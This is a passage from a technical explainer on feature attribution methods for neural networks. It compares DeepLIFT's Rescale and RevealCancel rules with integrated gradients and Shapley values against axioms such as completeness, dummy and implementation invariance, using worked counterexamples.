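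On the straight line, both differences equal 2α at the fraction α of the way. The gradient is 100·(2α)¹⁰⁰ for x₁ and (2α)¹⁰⁰ for x₂. To get the scores, integrated gradients averages each gradient and multiplies it by the change of 2:

IG₁ = 2 · ∫₀¹ 100·(2α)¹⁰⁰ dα = (100/101) · 2¹⁰¹

IG₂ = 2 · ∫₀¹ (2α)¹⁰⁰ dα = (1/101) · 2¹⁰¹

The credit splits 100 to 1, in proportion to the exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this split equitable and an equal split naive, and they make proportional splitting an axiom. Analytic functions, which are very smooth, can be approximated by sums of monomials given by their Taylor series. If the method is also linear and its scores converge along with the approximations, the axiom determines the scores for every analytic function, and they match those of integrated gradients.

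The equal split has some justification, though. Returning either feature to its baseline takes the output from 2¹⁰¹ to 0, so in that sense the two matter equally. But increasing a feature's difference from its baseline by 1 percent multiplies the output by about 2.7 for x₁ and by 1.01 for x₂. Someone who adopts the monomial rule has already decided that scores should reflect the second comparison more than the first.

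### An appealing axiom that integrated gradients violates

Demand monotonicity requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, then raising it with everything else fixed never lowers its score. This seems at least as reasonable as proportionality, but integrated gradients violates it.

In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ the whole output of 1. If x₁ increases to 4, the output rises to 3, but the score of x₁ drops to 0 because x₂ is now the smaller feature all along the line. The Shapley value of x₁ instead rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

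Sundararajan and Najmi single out the Shapley value with a baseline by combining demand monotonicity with completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry and affine scale invariance. Their proof also borrowed from cost sharing without checking that the shares stay non-negative. Lundstrom and colleagues fixed this by adding non-decreasing positivity. Two uniqueness theorems therefore share most of their axioms but lead to different methods.

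Economists had already found that nobody can have everything here. Friedman and Moulin (1999), in *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus*, studied additive methods that satisfy dummy, and considered four further axioms. Two of them are scale invariance and demand monotonicity. The others concern goods that are really the same: average cost pricing charges the same price for every unit, and an upper bound caps what anyone has to pay. Three pairs of these axioms each lead to a different kind of method:

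| Pair of axioms | Result |
|---|---|
| Scale invariance and average cost pricing | Aumann-Shapley prices |
| Scale invariance and demand monotonicity | Averages over orders, such as the Shapley value |
| Demand monotonicity and the upper bound | Serial cost sharing |

Friedman and Moulin show that no other combination is compatible with additivity and dummy. Therefore, no such method can satisfy even three of the four axioms.

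Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, connects the three methods to ways of rationing a scarce good. Aumann-Shapley corresponds to serving people in proportion to their claims, the Shapley value to serving them one at a time in random order, and serial cost sharing to giving everyone equal amounts until each claim is met.

For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), serial cost sharing raises both features together until x₂ reaches 1. It splits the output at that point, 8, equally between them, then gives x₁ the remaining 208 as x₁ rises alone to 5. The scores are 212 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, whereas the other two methods give x₂ 36 or 46. Serial cost sharing depends on the features' units, so it is poorly suited to inputs that mix ages and blood pressures. Pixels share a unit, so the method's lack of scale invariance is a weaker reason to reject it for images.

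Lundstrom and Razaviyayn cite Friedman and Moulin when they concede that a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist.

### What a uniqueness theorem proves

A uniqueness theorem identifies which method to use if one accepts its axioms, but it does not justify accepting them. Mucsányi and colleagues observe that papers of this kind start from different requirements, and that each usually concludes that only its own method meets all of them. They do not think any of the axioms is absolutely necessary.

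Their example is SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value, which they incorrectly present as the only method that satisfies completeness and strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity requires that if removing a feature always lowers the output at least as much in one model as in another, the feature must score at least as high in the first model. Sundararajan and Najmi had already shown that these two conditions don't single out the Shapley value without symmetry. For x₁·x₂·x₃, a method that always switches the features on in that order satisfies both conditions but gives all the credit to x₃, while the Shapley value gives each feature a third.

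Sundararajan and Najmi also question what Shapley's original theorem can establish for a model. The theorem concerns games in which each player is either present or absent, but a model needs a value for every feature, so someone has to choose what replaces an absent one. The options include a baseline value, an average over many baselines, and an average over the training examples that match the features still present. Each option defines a different game, and the Shapley value is unique only once the game is fixed.

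Different Shapley methods can give very different scores. In Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes data, averaging over matching training examples gave body mass index a much wider range of scores than sex. Adding a tiny amount of noise left no two patients with a shared value, and all ten features then received identical scores. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of methods makes the uniqueness result meaningless as a defence of "the" Shapley value.

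Defenders of axioms can accept most of this. Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. In their view, every attribution method rests on assumptions, and axioms make those assumptions explicit, so people who disagree over heatmaps can state and defend their modelling decisions instead. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn similarly treat their extra axioms as a guide to when integrated gradients is preferable.

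*Interpretability*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considers a setting of this kind, attributing the activity of one hidden layer to the layer before it. That activity is a vector, and no set of axes is obviously the right one. The post therefore requires that if rotating the axes puts the vector along a single axis, that axis gets all the credit. It argues that this requirement forces the straight line, but its proof sketch still relies on Friedman's theorem without the repair.

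The requirement is sensible for hidden layers but would be strange for a medical record, where no one rotates features such as age and blood pressure into each other. Not everyone accepts even the basic axioms, as one commenter on the post saw no need for completeness.

Like the economists' theorems, these theorems cover only methods that depend on the network through F alone, although Lundstrom and colleagues note that one could widen the definition to include the implementation. The theorems therefore don't compare integrated gradients with DeepLIFT, and excluding DeepLIFT requires an argument for implementation invariance itself.

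## How does DeepLIFT work, and which axioms does it break?

Integrated gradients and Shapley values require only the function F. DeepLIFT also requires the network's structure, because it assigns credit unit by unit. It has two rules for nonlinear units, Rescale and RevealCancel. Both satisfy completeness but can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. As a result, they also violate the dummy axiom, which is much harder to give up.

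### From two runs to a set of scores

Sundararajan and colleagues built their case against DeepLIFT on a small network, which also serves to show how the method works:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT first runs the network on the baseline and records the value of every unit, which Shrikumar and colleagues call the unit's reference activation. It then runs the network on the input and subtracts each unit's reference activation from its new value. The symbol Δ denotes this difference.

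| Quantity | At the baseline | At the input | Difference (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| ReLU(x₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h = ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| f = ReLU(h) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The output has risen by 1, and DeepLIFT has to divide this rise between x₁ and x₂. It works backwards from the output, dividing each unit's difference into contributions from the units that feed into it. The contributions to a unit t must add up to Δt, which Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta. Between the features and the output, this is the same as completeness. The bias of −1 in h is the same in both runs, so it drops out of the differences and gets no credit.

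For the bookkeeping, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. The multiplier from x to t is the contribution of x divided by the change in x:

m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx

A multiplier is like a slope measured over the whole change from baseline to input, whereas a gradient is measured over an infinitely small change. DeepLIFT uses two rules to calculate the multipliers for single steps through the network.

The Linear rule covers weighted sums. If y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, then Δy = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ, so xᵢ contributes wᵢΔxᵢ and its multiplier is the weight wᵢ.

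The Rescale rule covers nonlinear functions of one number, such as the ReLU. If y = σ(x), then x is the only possible source of the change in y and must receive all of it:

m(x→y) = Δy / Δx

A chain rule combines the steps. If the features xᵢ affect z through the units yⱼ, then

m(xᵢ→z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ→yⱼ) · m(yⱼ→z)

In the example, h changes by 2 and f by 1, so the multiplier of the last ReLU is ½. The weights in h are 1 for ReLU(x₁) and −1 for ReLU(x₂). Each inner ReLU's output changes by as much as its input, so both inner multipliers are 1. Multiplying the weights and multipliers along each path gives ½ for x₁ and −½ for x₂. The features change by 3 and 1, and multiplying by these changes gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5.

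The same arithmetic handles the cases where gradients fail. In the network that levels off once the sum of its two inputs reaches 1, Rescale gives each input a score of ½ at (1, 1), where the gradient is zero. For the single ReLU with a bias of −10, an input of 10.1 produces an output of 0.1. Rescale gives that input a score of 0.1, whereas gradient times input gives it 10.1.

A ratio of differences becomes unstable when Δx is close to zero, so Shrikumar and colleagues use the gradient there instead. Captum's *DeepLift*, a PyTorch implementation, by default does not divide by changes smaller than 10⁻¹⁰.

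### Why the scores always add up

Completeness holds because every step preserves the total. Suppose that the contributions of the features to each yⱼ add up to Δyⱼ, and that the contributions of the yⱼ to z add up to Δz. Then, by the chain rule,

Σᵢ Δxᵢ · m(xᵢ→z) = Σⱼ m(yⱼ→z) · Σᵢ Δxᵢ · m(xᵢ→yⱼ) = Σⱼ m(yⱼ→z) · Δyⱼ = Δz

Repeating the argument layer by layer extends it to a network of any depth.

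DeepLIFT also satisfies Sensitivity(a). A feature's score is a multiplier times the change in that feature, so unchanged features score zero. If only one feature has changed, it therefore receives the entire difference in output, by completeness. Completeness alone would not be enough, since path methods with detours are complete but can violate Sensitivity(a).

The proof covers weighted sums and functions of a single number, which is enough for many standard networks. It doesn't cover units that multiply two signals, as the gates in some recurrent networks do. If a gate and a signal both rise from 0 to 1, their product rises by 1, but the gradient at the input is 1 for each, so the credit adds up to 2. The documentation for Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, the original software, warns that one reimplementation, DeepExplain, uses gradients at such units and will probably lose completeness. It recommends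 another, DeepSHAP, whose rule for products keeps the total correct. Max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, can cause a similar problem.

A user can check for these problems, because Captum can return the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output.

Users of DeepLIFT must also choose which output to explain. Many classifiers end in a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a sigmoid of x₁ + x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0), where the output is 0.5. At (50, 0), the output is almost 1 and x₁ scores 0.5. At (100, 100), the output is also almost 1, but the two features share the rise of 0.5 and score 0.25 each. The score of x₁ has halved although its value has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore prefer to explain the number that goes into the sigmoid. Completeness then means that the scores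 add up to the change in that number, not to the change in the predicted probability.

### Two networks, one function

Now move the threshold of 1 to a different place in the network:

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

This computes the same function as f. If x₁ is at least 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) both equal x₁ − 1, so the outer ReLUs receive the same input. If x₁ is less than 1, neither outer ReLU receives a positive input, so both outputs are 0.

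Rescale gives g different scores. The unit ReLU(x₁ − 1) goes from 0 to 2 while x₁ goes from 0 to 3, so its multiplier is ⅔. The outer ReLU's input goes from 0 to 2 − 1 = 1, and its output does too, so its multiplier is 1. The score of x₁ is 3 × ⅔ = 2, and the score of x₂ is −1.

Integrated gradients uses the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), which consists of the points (3α, α). Along this line, both networks output ReLU(2α − 1), which is zero for the first half. In the second half, the gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Averaging the gradients over the whole line and multiplying by the changes in the inputs gives attributions of 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂.

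| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

Rescale gives different attributions for f and g because the threshold applies at different points in the two networks. Without the threshold, x₁ would raise the output by 3 and x₂ would lower it by 1, for a total of 2. The threshold reduces that total to 1. In f, it applies after the two features are combined, so Rescale halves both scores, to 1.5 and −0.5. In g, it applies only to x₁, whose score drops from 3 to 2 while x₂ stays at −1.

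Sundararajan and colleagues trace the problem to the chain rule, which they say holds for gradients but not for ratios of finite differences. The inequality they give to show this is mistaken, because in the single chain it describes, from a through b to c, Δb cancels and (Δc/Δb) · (Δb/Δa) equals Δc/Δa. If a network has only one input, completeness fixes that input's score, so no rewiring can change it.

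DeepLIFT's problems arise when features are combined. A partial derivative measures the effect of x₁ with x₂ fixed, but the multiplier of ½ in f measures how the last ReLU responded to changes in both features at once. DeepLIFT applies this multiplier to each feature separately, so a feature's score depends on which other features have been combined with it before a nonlinear unit. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that Rescale amounts to applying integrated gradients one layer at a time, which helps explain why the two methods often agree, as they do on f.

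In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018), DeepLIFT's developers acknowledge the loss of implementation invariance and present it as a tradeoff for avoiding a numerical integral. They expect the scores of equivalent networks to be "slightly different", but in the example the score of x₂ doubles.

### Scores for a network that does nothing

The next step is to put f and g side by side and subtract one from the other. The combined network computes f − g, which is zero for every input. It depends on neither feature, so the dummy axiom requires both scores to be zero. But the last layer is a weighted sum with weights 1 and −1, and the Linear rule subtracts the scores along with the outputs:

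(1.5, −0.5) − (2, −1) = (−0.5, 0.5)

The scores add up to zero, as completeness requires, so they would pass a check like Captum's. Their size is also arbitrary. If we multiply the last layer's weights by 1,000, the network still always outputs zero, but the scores become −500 and 500.

One can also attach this idle network to a useful one. Adding c copies of f − g to f leaves the function unchanged and moves the Rescale scores to

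(1.5 − 0.5c, −0.5 + 0.5c)

With a suitable c, these can be any two numbers that add up to 1. Completeness still fixes the total, but the function no longer limits how Rescale splits it.

Rescale also breaks non-decreasing positivity, the axiom that forbids negative scores when no feature can lower the output. The function x₁ + x₂ rises with both features, but if a network computes it as x₁ + x₂ + 8(f − g), Rescale gives x₁ a score of 3 − 4 = −1 at (3, 1).

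If DeepLIFT breaks either dummy or implementation invariance, it also breaks the other. When two networks compute the same function but receive different scores, subtracting one from the other produces a network whose output is always zero but which has nonzero scores. Conversely, suppose that a network's output never depends on some feature. Fixing that feature at its baseline value gives an equivalent network in which the feature has no connection to the output. DeepLIFT always gives such a feature a score of zero, so if it were implementation invariant, the feature would also score zero in the original network.

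A defender of DeepLIFT therefore can't reject implementation invariance and keep the dummy axiom. They can keep at most a weaker condition, that a disconnected feature scores zero. That is enough for a lender whose model has no connection from a protected characteristic to its decision. But if connections exist and their effects cancel exactly, DeepLIFT could still give the characteristic a large score even though it doesn't affect the decision.

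### A second rule for nonlinear units

For their counterexample, Sundararajan and colleagues cite a 2016 preprint of DeepLIFT that had only the Linear and Rescale rules. Shrikumar and colleagues added RevealCancel in 2017 for a reason other than the counterexample. They were worried about functions like min(x₁, x₂), which a network can compute as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At (1, 3), this ReLU's input is −2 and its output is 0. Its output is also 0 at the baseline of (0, 0), so its multiplier is 0 and Rescale passes no credit through it. As a result, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0, the same as with integrated gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading because both features matter to the minimum. The ReLU's input changed by −2 overall, but that is the sum of +1 from x₁ and −3 from x₂.

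RevealCancel keeps the two apart. It splits the change in a unit's input into a positive part Δx⁺ and a negative part Δx⁻, and averages the effect of each part over the two orders in which they could arrive. With x⁰ for the unit's input at the baseline,

Δy⁺ = ½[σ(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − σ(x⁰)] + ½[σ(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − σ(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½[σ(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − σ(x⁰)] + ½[σ(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − σ(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

The multipliers are Δy⁺/Δx⁺ for the positive part and Δy⁻/Δx⁻ for the negative part. Each part receives its Shapley value in a two-player game within a single unit. Adding Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ cancels every intermediate term and leaves σ(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − σ(x⁰), the whole change in the unit's output, so completeness still holds.

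For the minimum, Δx⁺ = 1 and Δx⁻ = −3. Adding the positive part first raises the ReLU's output by 1, and adding it second leaves the output unchanged, so Δy⁺ is the average, ½. By the same reasoning, Δy⁻ = −½. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from x₁, so x₁ scores 1 − ½ = ½ and x₂ scores ½. These scores match the Shapley values.

The Linear rule normally assigns everything that comes from a unit to the positive or the negative part of the next unit's change, depending on the sign of wᵢΔxᵢ. In the minimum example, the two halves of the ReLU's difference cancel, so wᵢΔxᵢ is zero and has no sign. A multiplier of zero would preserve the total but lose both halves, so Shrikumar and colleagues assign half the weight to each part of the next unit's change.

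RevealCancel also has a drawback. If a ReLU with a bias of −10 receives +12 from some features and −5 from others, it stays at zero because the total of 7 is below the threshold of 10. Rescale gives no feature any credit. RevealCancel gives +1 to the first group and −1 to the second, because the positive part would have activated the unit on its own. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer Rescale's answer if activity below the threshold is only noise.

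DeepLIFT's developers therefore used Rescale on the convolutional layers in their DNA work, which search for short patterns, and RevealCancel on the fully connected layer, which combines the results. The Kundaje Lab's software offers this combination as a setting for genomics. RevealCancel is much less widely available than Rescale. DeepSHAP, DeepExplain and Captum lack it, although *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes both rules. People who report DeepLIFT scores without naming a rule have often used Rescale.

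### RevealCancel fails on a different pair

RevealCancel gives f and g the same scores, 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂. In f, the last ReLU starts at −1 and receives +3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. The positive part adds 2 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, an average of 1.5. The negative part adds 0 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, an average of −0.5. In g, the last ReLU starts at 0 and receives +2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, and the averages are the same. Because the positive part comes entirely from x₁ and the negative part entirely from x₂ in both networks, the scores equal the function's Shapley values.

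With three features, one part has to hold more than one of them, and the wiring starts to matter. Suppose that all inputs lie between 0 and 10, as pixel values lie in a fixed range, and consider

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

A second network first passes x₁ − x₂ through an extra unit:

u = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 10) − 10

y = ReLU(u + x₃ − 1)

Since x₁ − x₂ is never below −10, the extra ReLU never clips its input, and u always equals x₁ − x₂. The two networks therefore give the same output on every allowed input.

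At (3, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the output rises from 0 to 2. In the first network, the input to the last ReLU is −1 at the baseline. The positive part of its change is 3 + 1 = 4, and the negative part is −1. The positive part adds 3 to the output if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so the average is Δy⁺ = 2.5 and the multiplier is 2.5/4 = 0.625. The negative part adds 0 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so the average is Δy⁻ = −0.5.

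In the second network, x₁ and x₂ have already combined into u, which rises by 2. The Linear rule uses only that total and puts all of it in the positive part, including the −1 from x₂. The positive part is now 2 + 1 = 3 and the negative part is 0. The output rises by 2, so all three features get a multiplier of ⅔.

| Method | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel | (1.875, −0.5, 0.625) | (2, −0.667, 0.667) |
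| DeepLIFT with Rescale | (2, −0.667, 0.667) | (2, −0.667, 0.667) |
| Integrated gradients | (2, −0.667, 0.667) | (2, −0.667, 0.667) |
| Shapley value | (2, −0.5, 0.5) | (2, −0.5, 0.5) |

Rescale is consistent on this pair but not on f and g, while RevealCancel does the reverse. Testing a rule on one pair of equivalent networks therefore can't establish that it is implementation invariant. Shrikumar and colleagues describe RevealCancel as an improved approximation of the Shapley value. It is only an approximation in this example because the Shapley value treats x₁, x₂ and x₃ as three separate players, while RevealCancel sorts them into two groups at each unit.

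Subtracting the second network from the first gives a network that outputs zero on every allowed input. RevealCancel assigns this network's inputs scores of about −0.125, 0.167 and −0.042, so RevealCancel also breaks the dummy axiom.

### Linearity and symmetry depend on the wiring

DeepLIFT satisfies linearity for a weighted sum of models if the network computes each model in its own branch and adds the weighted outputs in the last layer. For example, if an ensemble averages the outputs of five networks this way, its attribution scores are the average of theirs under either DeepLIFT rule.

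But the axiom is about functions, and different networks can compute the same sum. Two copies of f side by side compute 2f and receive Rescale scores of (3, −1). Doubling the output of g gives the same function but scores of (4, −2). If an engineer compressed an ensemble into one smaller network with identical outputs, the DeepLIFT scores could still change.

The same limitation applies to symmetry. DeepLIFT gives two features equal scores if their values and baselines are equal and swapping them changes the wiring only by reordering the hidden units. The axiom is stronger because it applies whenever swapping the features leaves the function unchanged.

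Rescale fails if we replace x₂ with x₂/3 in both f and g. Their difference is still zero everywhere, but at (3, 3) Rescale gives its two features scores of −0.5 and 0.5. Adding this difference to x₁ + x₂ gives a network that computes exactly x₁ + x₂. At (3, 3), the two features have the same value and the same role in this network, but Rescale gives them scores of 2.5 and 3.5.

RevealCancel fails on the second of the three-feature networks. The function treats x₁ and x₃ alike, but they get different scores because only x₁ goes through the extra unit. At (4, 5, 4), u changes by −1 and falls into the negative part, whose multiplier is 0.5, while x₃ falls into the positive part, whose multiplier is 0.625. The scores are 2 for x₁ and 2.5 for x₃. With the first network's wiring, both get 2.25.

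### The axioms by method

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey rate DeepLIFT much more favorably. Their matrix of methods and axioms lists completeness, Sensitivity(a), dummy, symmetry and linearity as satisfied unconditionally, and only implementation invariance as conditional. An appendix justifies Sensitivity(a), dummy, symmetry and linearity with the words "by construction".

That is right for completeness and Sensitivity(a) in standard networks. The network f − g, which uses only weighted sums and ReLUs, is a counterexample for the dummy axiom. Linearity and symmetry hold by construction only in a weaker sense, which concerns how the network is wired.

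The entry for implementation invariance is also wrong. In the survey, DeepLIFT satisfies this axiom if the user chooses Rescale and a suitable architecture, and the entry in another of its tables is just "yes (Rescale)". But Rescale gives f and g different scores, even on a very simple architecture. Elsewhere, Sarpong and Commey themselves mention discrete-gradient methods on ReLU networks as an example of completeness without implementation invariance, and DeepLIFT is a discrete-gradient method.

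The matrix also describes DeepLIFT's scores as continuous, meaning that they never jump when the input changes slightly. This is true for a single ReLU, and Shrikumar and colleagues count it as an advantage over gradients, but it fails once the network combines features. In g, at x₁ = 3, moving x₂ from 1.99 to 2.01 changes the last multiplier from 1 to 0, and the Rescale scores jump from (2, −1.99) to (0, 0). Integrated gradients, which the matrix also marks as continuous, can jump too. For min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero, all the credit switches from x₁ to x₂ when x₁ becomes larger than x₂.

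The table below applies each axiom to the function, as the axiom's definition requires. Where DeepLIFT satisfies an axiom only for certain wirings, the entry gives the condition. The DeepLIFT columns assume a network without products or max-pooling, the integrated gradients column assumes an exact integral, and the Shapley value uses a single baseline. Both DeepLIFT rules fail proportionality because adding an idle network to a plain sum of features changes the ratio of the features' scores.

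| Axiom | Rescale | RevealCancel | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity(a) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dummy | Only if the feature is disconnected | Only if the feature is disconnected | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | Only if the models have separate branches | Only if the models have separate branches | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry-preserving | Only if the wiring is symmetric | Only if the wiring is symmetric | Yes | Yes |
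| Non-decreasing positivity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proportionality | No | No | Yes | No |
| Implementation invariance | No | No | Yes | Yes |

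## How close is DeepLIFT to methods that satisfy the axioms?

Sundararajan and colleagues chose the tiny networks f and g to expose a flaw, so these examples are poor evidence of how far off DeepLIFT's scores are on an ordinary network. It is better to compare its scores with those of integrated gradients and the Shapley value, which satisfy the axioms. In networks of weighted sums and ReLUs, Rescale gives exactly the same scores as integrated gradients when there is only one hidden layer. The two can differ only when one nonlinear unit feeds into another.

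### One hidden layer

Take a network with a single layer of ReLUs and a weighted sum as its output:

F(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ · ReLU(zⱼ), where zⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ

Along the straight line that integrated gradients follows, zⱼ changes at a constant rate, from its baseline value zⱼ⁰ to zⱼ⁰ + Δzⱼ, because it is a weighted sum of the features. The gradient of F with respect to xᵢ is the sum over all units of vⱼ · wⱼᵢ · ReLU′(zⱼ), where ReLU′ is the unit's slope, 0 or 1. The weights are the same everywhere on the line, so only the slopes need averaging:

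∫₀¹ ReLU′(zⱼ⁰ + αΔzⱼ) dα = ΔReLU(zⱼ) / Δzⱼ

This is just the fact that a function's average slope over an interval is its total rise divided by the interval's length. But the right-hand side is also the Rescale multiplier, so both methods give

Aᵢ = Δxᵢ · Σⱼ vⱼ · wⱼᵢ · ΔReLU(zⱼ) / Δzⱼ

If Δzⱼ is zero, the unit doesn't change, and both methods use its gradient at that point. The argument also works for other smooth or piecewise-linear activation functions, such as the sigmoid.

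Among networks of this kind, Rescale therefore satisfies every axiom that integrated gradients does. If two such networks compute the same function, integrated gradients gives them the same scores, and so does Rescale. A counterexample to implementation invariance needs a network with at least two layers of nonlinear units, which f and g both have.

### What depth changes

With two hidden layers, the gradient along a route through the network contains the product of two units' slopes. Integrated gradients multiplies the slopes at each point on the line and then averages the products. Rescale instead computes one overall slope for each unit, called its multiplier, and multiplies the multipliers.

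Multiplying the slopes and then averaging can give a different result from averaging first. Suppose that two units each have slope 1 for half of the line and slope 0 for the other half. The product of their slopes averages ½ if both have slope 1 on the same half, and 0 if they have slope 1 on opposite halves. The product of their average slopes is ¼ in both cases.

There is a second problem, which is that a deeper unit's input no longer changes at a constant rate. Its overall slope may then differ even from its own average slope along the line. Both problems occur in g, which computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). On the way from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the features are 3α and α:

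| Part of the line | Slope of ReLU(x₁ − 1) | Input to the outer ReLU | Slope of the outer ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| α from 0 to ⅓ | 0 | Falls from 0 to −⅓ | 0 |
| α from ⅓ to ½ | 1 | Rises from −⅓ to 0 | 0 |
| α from ½ to 1 | 1 | Rises from 0 to 1 | 1 |

The outer ReLU is off for the first half of the line, so its average slope is ½. Rescale uses only the endpoints, between which the unit's input and output both go from 0 to 1, so it gets a slope of 1 and misses the input's dip below zero. ReLU(x₂) has slope 1 all along the line, so the dip accounts for the whole error in the score of x₂, which is −1 instead of −0.5. For x₁, the inner and outer ReLUs both have slope 1 only in the second half, so the product of their slopes averages ½ and integrated gradients gives 3 × ½ = 1.5. Rescale multiplies their overall slopes, ⅔ and 1, and gives 3 × ⅔ × 1 = 2.

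In f, by contrast, the inner ReLUs have slope 1 throughout. The outer ReLU's input then rises steadily, and the two methods agree.

Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, use the two methods as alternatives for projecting a network's internal units back onto an image. They describe DeepLIFT as a single-point estimate, though it uses two points, the baseline and the input, and none in between.

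By the same reasoning, Rescale equals integrated gradients at any depth if no unit whose slope changes along the line feeds into another whose slope changes. ReLU networks without biases meet this condition when the baseline is zero, because halving the features halves every unit's input, so each unit stays either on or off along the whole line. Both methods then reduce to gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues prove this for DeepLIFT using layer-wise relevance propagation, a related method that passes the output itself backwards instead of its difference from a baseline.

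Sarpong and Commey note that Rescale converges to integrated gradients as the step from baseline to input shrinks. In a ReLU network, the two agree exactly once the step is too short for any unit to switch on or off along the way. This offers little reassurance in practice, because the step from a black image to a photograph is large.

The gap between Rescale and integrated gradients cannot be bounded in terms of the function alone. Adding copies of the idle network f − g changes the Rescale scores by an arbitrarily large amount but leaves integrated gradients unchanged. Any useful bound must therefore refer to the particular network. Whether trained networks come near such extremes is an empirical question.

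### Trained networks and multiplied signals

Ancona and colleagues made the comparison easier by showing that Rescale is a modified gradient. An ordinary backward pass multiplies by the derivative at each nonlinear unit. Rescale replaces that derivative with the unit's multiplier, a change that takes a few lines of code in a standard library.

They tested the methods on networks that classify handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews. Rescale usually approximated integrated gradients well, especially on simple models. All the methods agreed on one of the film review networks, and they thought this was because the network was nearly linear. But that network had a single hidden layer, so Rescale and integrated gradients would have agreed on its score before any final sigmoid even if it had been far from linear.

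The exception was another film review network, an LSTM, which reads the words in order and whose gates multiply signals together. Ancona and colleagues found that Rescale diverged from integrated gradients there and failed to produce meaningful results. They illustrate the problem with the function

h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂)

When the input moves from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the first factor goes from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so h rises from 0 to 2. The backward pass uses the product's ordinary gradient at the input, which is 1 for the first factor and 2 for the second. The scores are therefore 3 × ⅔ × 1 = 2 for x₁ and 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 for x₂. They add up to 4, twice the actual change. Integrated gradients gives 4/3 and 2/3, which add up to 2.

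Completeness is easy to restore by setting each factor's multiplier to the average of the other factor's values at the baseline and the input. Here the multiplier is ½ for the first factor and 1 for the second. This choice is hard to dispute because Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree on a plain product of features. With this rule, x₁ and x₂ score 1 each and the total is right. But the scores still differ from those of integrated gradients. The rule is exact for the product alone but not for the whole calculation, because the first factor stays at zero for a third of the line and the second doesn't.

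Every attention layer in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, multiplies weights computed from the input by other signals computed from the input. The weights come from a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, so each weight depends on every number in the list. Rescale covers only functions of a single number, so it covers neither the multiplication nor the softmax. An implementation that falls back on ordinary gradients for these operations can lose completeness, just as it does with gates. The close agreement that Ancona and colleagues found on image networks is therefore weak evidence about transformers.

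### Linear models, and two different targets

In a network of only weighted sums, xᵢ contributes its total weight times its change, regardless of the other features' values. This contribution is also the Shapley value, because it doesn't depend on the order in which features are added. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) prove in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* that gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion (setting one feature at a time to zero) all give exact Shapley values for a linear model with a zero baseline.

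For Rescale, this result requires the nonlinear units themselves to behave linearly between baseline and input. The 2017 paper by Ancona and colleagues extends it to any network that behaves linearly, which is too broad for Rescale because the units' effects may only cancel in the output. For example, the network x₁ + x₂ + 8(f − g) always outputs x₁ + x₂, but at (3, 1) Rescale attributes −1 to x₁ and 5 to x₂, while the other methods give 3 and 1.

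Where integrated gradients and the Shapley value disagree, DeepLIFT cannot be close to both. On min(x₁, x₂), Rescale agrees with integrated gradients and RevealCancel with the Shapley value. How much this matters depends on the model. Feng and colleagues show that integrated gradients and the Shapley value coincide for any sum of smooth functions of single features, and for plain products. They differ when one feature in the product is raised to a higher power, as in x₁·x₂².

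Feng and colleagues also fitted ReLU networks to 10,000 simulated data points. When the true function was a sum over five separate features, the two methods gave similar scores on the fitted network. The scores differed more when the function contained interactions such as max(x₅, x₆), although Feng and colleagues judged that the differences were not excessively large. The data were tabular, with at most eight features, so the result may not extend to images or text.

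### Shapley values one unit at a time

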